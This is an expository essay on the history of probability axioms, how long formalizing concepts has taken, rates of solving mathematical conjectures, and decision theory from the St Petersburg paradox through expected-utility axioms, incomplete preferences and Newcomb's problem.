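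A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Anyone whose betting prices violate the axioms, leaving aside countable additivity, is open to one. In 1955, John Kemeny and others proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose prices obey the axioms.

The bets on A and B together are worth exactly as much as the bet on "A or B", so Ann is valuing the same thing differently because of how somebody describes it. This is Ramsey's main point. Critics object that people may refuse to bet, may value money unevenly, or may change the odds by betting, as when someone who bets a large sum on sleeping well lies awake because of it. These are good objections to measuring beliefs by actual bets, but they don't refute Ramsey's main point.

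In 1998, James Joyce gave an argument for the axioms that doesn't rely on bets. Suppose someone believes "heads" and "tails" each to degree 0.6. If we score errors by their squares, the total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 however the coin lands. Believing each to degree 0.5 would reduce it to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Joyce proved that, for a range of error measures, beliefs that violate the axioms can always be improved in this way.

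In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox gave another argument for the rules of probability. He assumed that a single number represents how plausible a statement is, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" is a function F of the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. We can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" by combining either the first two or the last two statements first, and the answers must agree, so F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)). If F is smooth enough, the only solutions are multiplication and rescaled versions of it, and the assumption about "not A" then leads to the addition rule. Probability is therefore essentially the only consistent system that satisfies Cox's assumptions. However, the proof needs a large and varied set of statements, and Joseph Halpern later constructed a finite example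 in which it fails. People who think that plausibility needs more than one number can also reject the first assumption.

### Alternatives to the axioms

De Finetti defended additivity for finitely many events but rejected countable additivity. In a lottery with a ticket for every whole number, someone with no reason to favour any ticket might want to be equally confident in each, but countable additivity forbids this. It requires them to be at least 99 per cent confident that the winner is in some finite set of tickets, whatever their evidence, and de Finetti did not think rationality could require that.

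The other side has a Dutch book argument. A person who gives each ticket probability zero should be willing to give away, for every ticket, a bet that pays £1 if that ticket wins. Exactly one will win, so the person is certain to lose £1. But no finite number of these bets guarantees a loss, so the argument convinces only someone who already thinks that infinite collections of bets should count. Kolmogorov defended the axiom as convenient, which seems more honest than either side's claim about rationality.

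Other theories change the axioms. One treats conditional probability as basic and derives ordinary probability from it. *Probability and Chance* notes that conditional probabilities can then be defined even when the condition has probability zero.

Imprecise probability replaces the single number with a range. For a coin she has never seen, Ann might say only that the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. She would buy a bet that pays £100 on heads for £30 or less, sell one for £70 or more, and do neither at £50. This distinguishes her ignorance from knowledge that the coin is fair. The lower limits do not have to add up. Here they are 0.3 for heads and 0.3 for tails, but 1 for "heads or tails". With ranges, the theory sometimes does not determine which of two options she should choose.

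Game-theoretic probability, which Shafer and Vovk developed from Ville's work, starts from betting instead of measure. The probability of an event is the smallest sum a gambler needs at the start to be sure of having £1 if the event happens, without ever risking debt. For two heads in two fair tosses, 25p is enough. The gambler stakes all of it on heads, has 50p if the first toss is heads, and stakes that on heads again. This approach does not need a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes. A weather forecaster can announce a chance of rain each morning without a view about the whole year. A gambler who turns £1 into £1,000 by betting at the announced odds has strong evidence against the forecasts.

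## What set the pace, and was probability unusually slow?

How long it took to formalize probability depends on when the work began, and at least five starting dates are defensible. The finishing date in this table is always 1933, when Kolmogorov's book appeared.

| Start | Event | Years to 1933 | What the start assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1654 | The Pascal–Fermat letters | 279 | Formalization begins when people can calculate |
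| 1713 | Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* | 220 | It begins with a general definition |
| 1900 | Hilbert's lecture | 33 | It begins when somebody asks for axioms |
| 1909 | Borel's strong law | 24 | It begins when the main ideas are available |
| 1930 | Nikodym's theorem | 3 | It begins when the last piece of mathematics is available |

The two longest durations include almost two centuries when hardly anyone was looking for axioms. The shortest is little more than the time Kolmogorov needed to combine existing work and write it up.

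A forecaster could not have used the last two starting points, because nobody recognized them at the time. In 1930 Nikodym's theorem was a result about integration, and nobody knew that a theory of probability would need it. The short durations also depend heavily on the finishing date. If we count to Doob's 1953 textbook instead, the 3 years since Nikodym's theorem become 23.

### Why did it take so long?

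One explanation is that the necessary mathematics was missing. Kolmogorov suggested this in a preface that Shafer and Vovk quote. He wrote that the analogy between probability and measure was clear after Lebesgue, but somebody still had to free measure from geometry, and Fréchet did so in 1915. Several people then came close to Kolmogorov's system within a few years. In 1932 Stanisław Ulam announced that he and Zbigniew Łomnicki, both mathematicians in Lwów, could construct probabilities for a series of independent experiments on abstract sets. Shafer and Vovk think Ulam's axioms would not have been new to Kolmogorov. If people in Moscow and Lwów reached nearly the same axioms independently, the available mathematics probably mattered more than one person's talent.

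But missing mathematics explains only part of the delay. Kolmogorov's first five axioms need no measure theory, and Bohlmann had most of their content by 1908. Most of the advanced mathematics was also in print by 1919, 14 years before Kolmogorov's book.

Another explanation is that nobody needed axioms while the classical rules were enough. This changed when mathematicians began to study infinite series of random quantities. In 1925 Aleksandr Khinchin and Kolmogorov asked when such a series converges, and Khinchin had to turn the question into one about length. If the first quantity had three possible values with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, he cut the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of those lengths. He then cut each piece in proportion to the probabilities of the second quantity, and did the same for each later quantity, so that one random point in the interval determined the whole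 series.

In a 1928 article, Kolmogorov avoided the detour through length, but he had to define the probability of convergence specially, as a limit of a limit of a limit of ordinary probabilities. Having to invent a definition for each new theorem is a good reason to want axioms. Shafer and Vovk think dissatisfaction with the detour must also have been one motive for his 1933 book.

Nobody had stated the problem before Hilbert did in 1900, which may also have mattered. Laemmel and Broggi responded within seven years. However, most of the decisive ideas came from people working on something else. Borel had started from infinite series in complex analysis, and Daniell was generalizing the integral. Fréchet regarded probability as an application of mathematics, and according to Shafer and Vovk he did not think he was axiomatizing it. Hilbert's lecture probably drew attention to the problem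 without doing much to solve it.

The last explanation is that few people worked on the subject. Britain produced little mathematical work on probability in the early twentieth century, and in France the philosophical side of the subject interested only a small circle around Borel. Results got lost in such a small field. In 1921 Daniell, an Englishman working in Texas, used his integral to construct a theory of the random motion that Wiener became famous for. Nobody seems to have noticed until Stephen Stigler came across it in the 1970s. But Laplace and Poincaré were among the best mathematicians of their times, and both wrote at length about probability without looking for axioms, so more people with the same interests would probably have produced more applications.

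The record fits a combination of the first two explanations best. Until about 1900 there was little need for axioms, and after that the lack of an abstract theory of measure held back anyone who wanted to cover infinite series. An important eighteenth- or nineteenth-century problem that went unsolved for lack of axioms would cast doubt on the first claim. Bertrand's paradoxes come closest, but Poincaré and Borel resolved them with the classical rules. A complete abstract system from before 1915 would count against the second claim.

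It also matters that axioms in Hilbert's sense were new. Giuseppe Peano published axioms for arithmetic in 1889, Hilbert for geometry in 1899, and Ernst Zermelo for sets in 1908. People had been doing arithmetic for thousands of years by 1889, so probability went from practice to axioms faster, but its axioms came 25 to 44 years after these three systems.

### How long did other concepts take?

The next table gives comparable dates for seven other concepts. Each starting point is the most natural one for its subject, but others are possible.

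| Concept | Start | Exact theory | Years | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Leibniz's first paper on calculus, 1684 | Karl Weierstrass's lectures, about 1861 | 177 | A pressing need |
| Machine chess | Poe's essay, 1836 | Shannon's paper, 1950 | 114 | Computers |
| Secrecy | Auguste Kerckhoffs's rules for ciphers, 1883 | Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, 1982 | 99 | A theory of computational difficulty |
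| Causation | Sewall Wright's path diagrams, 1921 | Judea Pearl's calculus of interventions, 1995 | 74 | A notation for interventions |
| Information | Ralph Hartley's measure, 1928 | Shannon's theory, 1948 | 20 | The use of probabilities |
| Computability | Hilbert and Ackermann's decision problem, 1928 | Church and Alan Turing, 1936 | 8 | An exact idea of an algorithm |
| Games | Borel's paper on strategies, 1921 | John von Neumann's theorem, 1928 | 7 | A proof for games of any size |

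The history of limits is most like that of probability. To find the slope of the curve y = x², Newton and Leibniz in effect divided (x + h)² − x² by h, which gives 2x + h, and then dropped the h. They treated h as different from zero when they divided by it and as zero afterwards. In 1734 George Berkeley mocked such increments as "the ghosts of departed quantities", but the calculus kept giving right answers.

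Weierstrass's definition removes the difficulty. The limit is 2x if, for every margin ε, there is a δ such that the ratio is within ε of 2x whenever h is closer to zero than δ but not equal to it. In this example δ = ε works. The definition uses only inequalities, which Leibniz understood. Mathematicians began to want such a definition in the nineteenth century, when they were working with infinite sums of waves and could no longer trust their intuitions about convergence.

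Secrecy is a better example of missing mathematics. Kerckhoffs required that a cipher remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In 1949 Shannon defined perfect secrecy, which means that seeing the encrypted message does not change the probability of any possible original. A cipher can satisfy this definition only if the key is at least as long as the message, which excludes most ciphers that people want to use. Goldwasser and Micali required only that no efficient algorithm could learn anything about the message from its encrypted form. Stating this exactly required the theory of computational difficulty that computer scientists had developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

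Information needed probability theory. Hartley measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages, so one of four messages carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Shannon weighted the messages by their probabilities. If these are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the average is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

This is also the average length of the best code for these messages, which uses 0, 10, 110 and 111.

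Causation was slow to be formalized for a different reason. The mathematics is fairly simple, but many statisticians distrusted talk of causes. When a barometer falls, a storm becomes more likely, but pushing the needle down by hand has no effect on the weather. Conditional probability describes only the first case. Wright's diagrams had already separated causes from correlations, but a general notation for interventions, such as pushing the needle, became common only in the 1990s. A rival notation, which compares what would happen to the same person with and without a treatment, is still widely used, so researchers have settled on two formalisms.

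Soares and Fallenstein use the chess example to show that ideas can look obvious afterwards and still be hard to see in advance. That is a fair point, but the 114 years between Poe's essay and Shannon's paper do not measure how difficult the theory was. Shannon's ideal player works backwards from the end of the game, as Pascal did with the interrupted match 182 years before Poe's essay. Pascal averaged the two possible continuations, while Shannon's player takes the best continuation on its own moves and the worst on the opponent's. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo exhibited a machine that could win with a king and rook against a king. Poe's contemporaries had no computer, and therefore no reason to work out the theory.

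The short durations all start from a sharp question or a first attempt at a mathematical theory, and they become long when counted from earlier informal practice. People used algorithms in antiquity, and in 1713 a man named Waldegrave solved a card game by having the players choose at random between strategies, 215 years before von Neumann's theorem. Probability does not look unusually slow in comparison. Its 279 years are comparable with the other waits that start from informal practice, although its 33 years from Hilbert's call are somewhat longer than the 7 to 20 years for games, computability and information.

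### The physics half of Hilbert's problem

Hilbert's sixth problem provides something like a control for these comparisons because it covered mechanics as well as probability. For mechanics, Hilbert wanted mathematicians to work out the "limiting processes" that lead from atoms to the laws of continuous matter, such as a flowing fluid. He posed both parts in the same year. The probability part took 33 years, while a comparable result for fluids took 125 and covers only very thin gases.

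The usual route is to derive the Boltzmann equation of 1872 from Newton's laws for colliding particles, and then derive the equations of fluid motion from the Boltzmann equation. The Boltzmann equation describes how many particles of a gas have each position and velocity.

According to Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, nobody could formulate the first step as a clear mathematical question until Harold Grad did so in 1958. The step concerns what happens as the number of particles N grows and their diameter ε shrinks, but these can change together in many ways. A moving particle sweeps out a tube whose cross-section is proportional to ε², so it collides with others at a rate proportional to Nε². Grad specified that Nε² should stay fixed.

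Oscar Lanford proved the first step in 1975, but only for a small fraction of the average time between a particle's collisions. That average is about a billionth of a second in ordinary air (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026, *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*). Longer times are harder because the Boltzmann equation treats two particles that are about to collide as independent. This assumption fails if they have collided before or have each collided with the same third particle, and the number of such histories grows rapidly with time.

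In 2024 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma proved that these histories contribute a negligible amount for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a well-behaved solution. In *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), they extended the result to particles in a periodic box, where the particles can keep meeting, and combined it with earlier work on the second step to derive the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. They concluded that they had resolved Hilbert's problem as far as it concerns this route.

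Other mathematicians accept the achievement but describe it more narrowly. Deng's citation in the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) mentions the Boltzmann equation "for rarefied gases" but not the equations of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Yu Deng*, which announces another award, credits the three with solving "part of the problem" and calls the general question "essentially unsolved".

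The main reservation follows from Grad's condition. If Nε² stays fixed, the total volume of the particles is proportional to Nε³, so it shrinks to zero as ε does. For example, a million particles with a diameter of 1/1000 fill about 0.05 per cent of a box of side 1, while the molecules of a liquid are closely packed. A critical note, *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025), therefore calls the result "a rescaled gas" and denies that it describes a true fluid. Bodineau and colleagues are more appreciative but agree that the direct limit for dense fluids is far from understood.

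The 2025 theorem on the Boltzmann equation also restricts the collision rate. The rate has to grow without limit to produce a fluid, but the theorem requires it to stay well below √(log|log ε|), which is about 1.8 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and only 2.3 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Such slow growth is enough for a theorem about limits, but it gives no practical guarantee for a real gas.

The work is continuing quickly. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) replaces hard spheres with particles that repel each other at short distances. Deng, Jiang and Wu note that a preprint OpenAI released in October 2026 proves a similar result in three dimensions for a class of forces that can include attraction. The problem remains open for forces with unlimited range. On a broad reading, Hilbert's problem also covers theories he could not have known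 about, such as quantum Yang–Mills theory.

This comparison makes it hard to believe that a famous statement of the problem set the pace for probability. The probability half required mathematicians to choose assumptions from which they could derive theorems they mostly knew already, while the fluids half required them to prove a new and very difficult theorem. As long as they started from Newton's laws, they could not avoid this proof by choosing different assumptions.

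### Attempts that did not succeed

All the concepts in the table eventually got an exact theory. Some equally serious projects did not.

Leibniz wanted a universal language in which people could settle disputes by calculating. In 1679 he tried giving each simple concept a number and multiplying these to get numbers for compound concepts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", meaning a rational animal, is 6. "All humans are animals" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. To make this work in general, he needed a complete list of simple concepts, which no one has found.

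One part of Leibniz's project stalled for lack of a list, but another survived as formal logic, which Gottlob Frege put into roughly its modern form in 1879. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell then tried to derive all of mathematics from logical axioms in *Principia Mathematica*. As Yang-Hui He recounts in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the theorems of Gödel, Church and Turing ended the hope of axiomatizing all of mathematics.

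Carnap's inductive logic failed in a less obvious way. From the 1940s he looked for a purely logical rule that would determine how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Suppose m of the n balls drawn so far are white and the rest are black. In 1952 Carnap published a family of rules under which the probability that the next ball is white is

(m + λ/2)/(n + λ),

where λ says how slowly we should learn from experience. After ten white balls in ten draws, λ = 2 gives Laplace's answer of 11/12, and λ = 20 gives 2/3. As λ grows without limit, the answer approaches 1/2, as in Boole's example, and we learn nothing. Carnap found no purely logical reason to prefer one value. The mathematics is exact and statisticians still use these formulas, but they do not provide the single measure of support he was after. A theory of agency could stall in the same way, with precise definitions that depend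 on a number nobody can justify.

Failures like these seldom appear in lists of how long formalization took, because they have no finishing date. Conclusions drawn from such lists therefore suffer from survivorship bias, since they rest almost entirely on successes. If 100 concepts each had a constant 1 per cent chance per year of getting an exact theory, the average wait would be 100 years. After 50 years, about 39 of them would have a theory, and the average wait for those 39 would be only 23 years. A historian who studied only those successes would underestimate the average wait by a factor of about four.

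### How long do mathematical problems stay open?

Lists of mathematical conjectures can reduce this bias because they can include those still open. In 2010, *New Scientist* published an estimate, based on 18 solved problems, that P versus NP had about a 50 per cent chance of being settled by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Readers objected that the method ignored unsolved problems.

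Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. In the simplest model that fitted, an open conjecture has the same chance of being solved every year. They estimated this chance, called the hazard rate, at 0.01, which means an average wait of 100 years and a median of 69.

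They had little confidence in this model. The number of new conjectures had been tripling about every 55 years, roughly in step with the world's population, so most were young. Many that were resolved within a few years or decades were probably missing from the data because they never became famous. The data were also consistent with several alternatives to a constant hazard rate.

Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41 per cent. Their rate gives this figure for the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed (1 − e^(−0.53) = 0.41). But the problem was still open in 2012, and for the remaining 12 years the same rate gives only 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11 per cent. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024.

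Bergal used a similar list in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, and found that half of the conjectures were settled within about 117 years. If conjectures are settled at a constant rate, this implies an average wait of 169 years, well above Hisano and Sornette's figure of 100. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the waits look too short, and that especially hard conjectures may be more famous, which would make the waits look too long.

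The time it takes to prove a conjecture varies enormously. Kang, Fu and colleagues' table of proved conjectures, in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024), lists 8 years for the Adams conjecture in topology and 78 for the Heawood conjecture about colouring maps. These rates are also going out of date. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that made substantial use of AI, lists 717 records of named open problems, of which only 103 remained open and 93 were partly resolved. Of the 329 with a known date, 68 were from before 1990. People write papers mainly about problems on which they have made progress, so these figures don't measure the success rate, but they make a steady 1 per cent per year hard to believe now.

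A more basic difficulty is that proving a conjecture differs from finding a definition. A conjecture has an exact statement, so everybody can recognize a proof. In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, someone who has stated a theorem but can't prove it yet can write "sorry" in place of the proof and carry on. People working on probability in 1850 were still looking for the statement itself, as people working on agency are today.

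Finding a definition can be quicker because researchers are free to choose assumptions that make their work easier, as Kolmogorov did with countable additivity. But it can also be slower, because no proof can establish that a definition is the right one. People may go on disagreeing after the mathematics is finished, or accept a definition and later replace it, as happened with secrecy.

In the physics half of Hilbert's problem, mathematicians took 58 years to find the exact question about particles and another 67 to get from there to the fluid equations of a dilute gas. A list of conjectures would date the problem from 1958 and leave out the first 58 years.

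## How far has decision theory been formalized?

Decision theory is the oldest part of the theory of agency, and it grew out of the mathematics of chance. Under Huygens's rule of 1657, a gamble is worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. In 1713, Nicolaus Bernoulli found a game for which this rule gives an absurd answer.

In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average prize is

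1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. By Huygens's rule, the player should give everything they own for a single game, although three times in four they will win $4 or less.

In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramér wrote to Nicolaus Bernoulli that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* credits this letter with the first clear statement that extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot. Cramér suggested that the value of money might grow like its square root. In his version of the St. Petersburg game, the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on. The average of their square roots is about 1.71, and squaring that gives the game a worth of about 2.9 coins.

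Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a similar solution, using logarithms, in the journal of the St Petersburg academy in 1738. For a player with no other money, prizes of $2, $4 and $8 have utilities of 1, 2 and 3 (in logarithms to base 2). The average utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, which is the utility of $4, so the game is worth $4 to that player.

Larger prizes bring the paradox back. If the prizes are $4, $16, $256 and so on, each the square of the one before, their base-2 logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the average utility is infinite. Bernoulli's rule gave sensible answers to practical questions, such as whether a merchant should insure a cargo, but he had no argument that people should maximize average utility, or that utility should be a logarithm rather than a square root.

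### From preferences to numbers

In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed working backwards from a person's preferences to her utilities and degrees of belief. Suppose Ann would rather have a holiday than a bicycle. If she doesn't mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the bicycle on tails or the other way round, she must think heads and tails equally likely. We can then use the coin to measure her utilities. A piano is halfway in utility between the bicycle and the holiday if she is indifferent between having the piano and tossing the coin for the other two. Once we know her utilities, we can infer her other degrees of belief from her choices among bets.

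John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern needed numerical utilities for their theory of games, because their players sometimes choose strategies at random. They gave axioms in 1944 and published the proof in 1947. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the modern version, which concerns preferences between gambles with known probabilities:

1. Completeness: for any A and B, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
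2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when the chance of C is high enough.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

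The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which we can choose freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

We construct the function by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, for any outcome in between there is a probability p such that the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The outcome's utility is p. The walker with the umbrella was indifferent when the chance of rain was 0.3, so a walk with the umbrella has utility 0.7 on this scale, or 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. By independence, we can replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with its equivalent gamble between the best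 and the worst. Only the total chance of the best outcome then matters, and that chance is the gamble's expected utility.

If continuity also applies to gambles with infinitely many prizes, the St Petersburg game cannot have infinite utility. If it did, any chance of playing it, however small, would be better than every ordinary prize, which continuity rules out. Utility must therefore have an upper limit.

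Nobody disputes the theorem itself, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains computer-checked proofs of it. The theorem shows only that we can describe the agent's choices as if it were maximizing expected utility. It doesn't require the agent to calculate anything.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences. If Ann would rather win £100 if it rains tomorrow than if a coin lands heads, she considers rain more likely than heads. Savage's axioms ensure that comparisons like this fit exactly one assignment of probabilities. He published them 216 years after Daniel Bernoulli's paper, about as long as the 220 years between Jacob Bernoulli's book and Kolmogorov's axioms for probability.

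### Allais and Ellsberg

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people violate independence. We can present them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

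Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, but prefer D to C, because an 11 per cent chance of winning hardly differs from a 10 per cent chance. No utility function fits both preferences. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they can't be a reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so a utility function that ranks A above B must also rank C above D.

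Savage himself first chose A and D. After arranging the choices by ticket, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his second choice. People who stand by A and D can say that winning nothing is worse when they could have had a sure million. If we count this disappointment as part of the outcome, their preferences no longer violate independence. But then we need to limit how finely we describe outcomes. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that without such a limit, any series of choices would satisfy the axioms.

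In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a common pattern of preferences that Savage's probabilities can't represent. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow" for the same prize. The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, but the second implies the opposite, since yellow wins in both of its bets.

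Imprecise probabilities can explain both choices. The probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A cautious person who judges each bet by its lowest probability prefers red to black (1/3 against 0) and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3). The experiments show that the axioms describe people poorly, but they don't show whether such caution is reasonable, so the axioms could still be the right standard for an ideal agent.

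### Must an agent be able to compare everything?

Completeness is harder to defend even as a standard. In 1962 Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives an example. Someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

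The main argument that rational agents must satisfy the axioms is that agents who violate them could be made to lose money for certain. Gustafsson gives the example of an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant one to the full one. A dean can charge him $20 for each of three trades to a contract he prefers, which leaves him with his original contract and $60 less. This scheme, called a money pump, resembles a Dutch book but exploits preferences instead of degrees of belief.

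An academic who sees the scheme coming can stop before completing the circle, but Gustafsson describes another scheme that works even then. The dean announces three offers in advance. The academic can pay $20 now to settle on the full professorship. If he declines, he can have the associate post, and if he declines that too, he can have the assistant post. If he declines everything, he keeps the full professorship for free. He knows he would accept the third offer, since he prefers the assistant post to the full one. At the second offer he would therefore choose between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate one. This means his choice at the start is between the associate post and the full professorship for $20, so he pays $20 for something he could have kept for free.

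The money pump for completeness is weaker. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, since they don't prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since they don't prefer the album. They lose a dollar, but they could have refused either swap without acting against a preference. Thornley proposes preventing the loss with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Someone who has given up the egg will then keep the album. Thornley also proves that agents with transitive strict preferences who know all the offers in advance can follow this policy without acting against a preference.

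Gustafsson rejects policies like Thornley's because he thinks a rational choice should depend only on the options still open. On his view, two people who hold the album and can swap it for the egg minus a dollar face the same decision, whatever they once owned. Thornley's policy lets one of them swap but not the other. This seems a minor drawback, since the person who may not swap gives up nothing they prefer to the album. Bales nevertheless suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds as a prediction about advanced AI systems, though he doesn't defend this at length.

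He also points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of a disaster, and the same penny to avoid a risk a thousand times smaller. That may be foolish, but the agent is not certain to lose, because each penny does reduce its risk.

The mathematics doesn't require completeness. Suppose an agent has two utility functions, one that ranks the egg slightly above the album and one that ranks it slightly below, with each difference worth more than a dollar. If the agent prefers one thing to another only when both functions rank it higher, it has exactly the gap that Thornley describes. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for a family of utility functions that may be infinite.

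We can do the same with probabilities. Ann put the probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.7 for the coin she had never seen. If she prefers an option only when it is better for every probability in that range, she can't compare a £100 bet on heads with a sure £50. If she instead counts an option as at least as good whenever some probability in the range supports it, she can compare everything, but her preferences aren't transitive: £50 is at least as good as the bet, and the bet is at least as good as £51, but she prefers £51 to £50. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies rules between these extremes, which satisfy completeness and transitivity only in part.

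The dispute is relevant to how AI systems are trained. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of training them on human preferences, in which people must always pick one of two answers. The resulting data can't show that someone found the answers incomparable.

### Newcomb's problem

All these axioms leave out how an agent should work out what will happen if it acts. This is usually obvious, but in 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, in which it is not. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

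Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by how good the outcome is likely to be given that you take the action. If the predictor is right with probability r, whichever choice people make, the expected winnings are

one box: r × $1,000,000
both boxes: (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking one box is better if the predictor's accuracy, r, is more than 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. At 99 per cent accuracy, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

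Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, your choice can't change what is already in the box. If q is your probability that the box contains the million, taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a third answer in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that more than one physical system can compute, just as two calculators can compute the same sum. Under this theory, an agent chooses the output that would have the best results across all the systems that compute its function. An accurate predictor has in effect already run the agent's function, so the agent should take one box.

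The same disagreement arises when someone copies an agent. Suppose you and an exact duplicate, in separate rooms, can each cooperate or defect. You each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting gains you $1,000 if we hold the duplicate's choice fixed, so under causal decision theory you both defect and get $1,000 each. Under the other two theories, you both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

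### A hard case for each theory

In the traditional objection to evidential decision theory, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking would then be evidence of cancer, so the theory seems to imply that you should give up a harmless pleasure. Its defenders reply that people who notice their desire to smoke already have this evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject evidential decision theory, but they call this example "badly confused" and recommend abandoning it.

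*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) offers a better example. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light, red for tails and green for heads, that is right nine times in ten. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. After each round, they erase his memory of it. John knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he now sees red.

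If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90 per cent. If he does pay, the two lights are either red and red or green and red. In the first case the second light adds no information, and the probability is 90 per cent. In the other case the lights cancel out, and it is 50 per cent. He doesn't know which case he is in, so his probability is between the two. Paying is therefore good news, and under evidential decision theory he pays, although paying can't affect the coin.

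Isaacs and Levinstein consider a reply. Some philosophers think that John learns only that he sees a red light at least once, and on that view paying doesn't improve his odds. But this view has strange consequences of its own. It implies that if each signal were a series of flashes that always included both colours, John could learn nothing about the coin from it.

Causal decision theory has trouble with the Death in Damascus problem. A man in Damascus knows that Death will come for him tomorrow, in whichever city an infallible prediction places him. He can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost equivalent to $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Under the theory, expecting to stay gives him a reason to flee, since he then expects Death in Damascus, and expecting to flee gives him a reason to stay.

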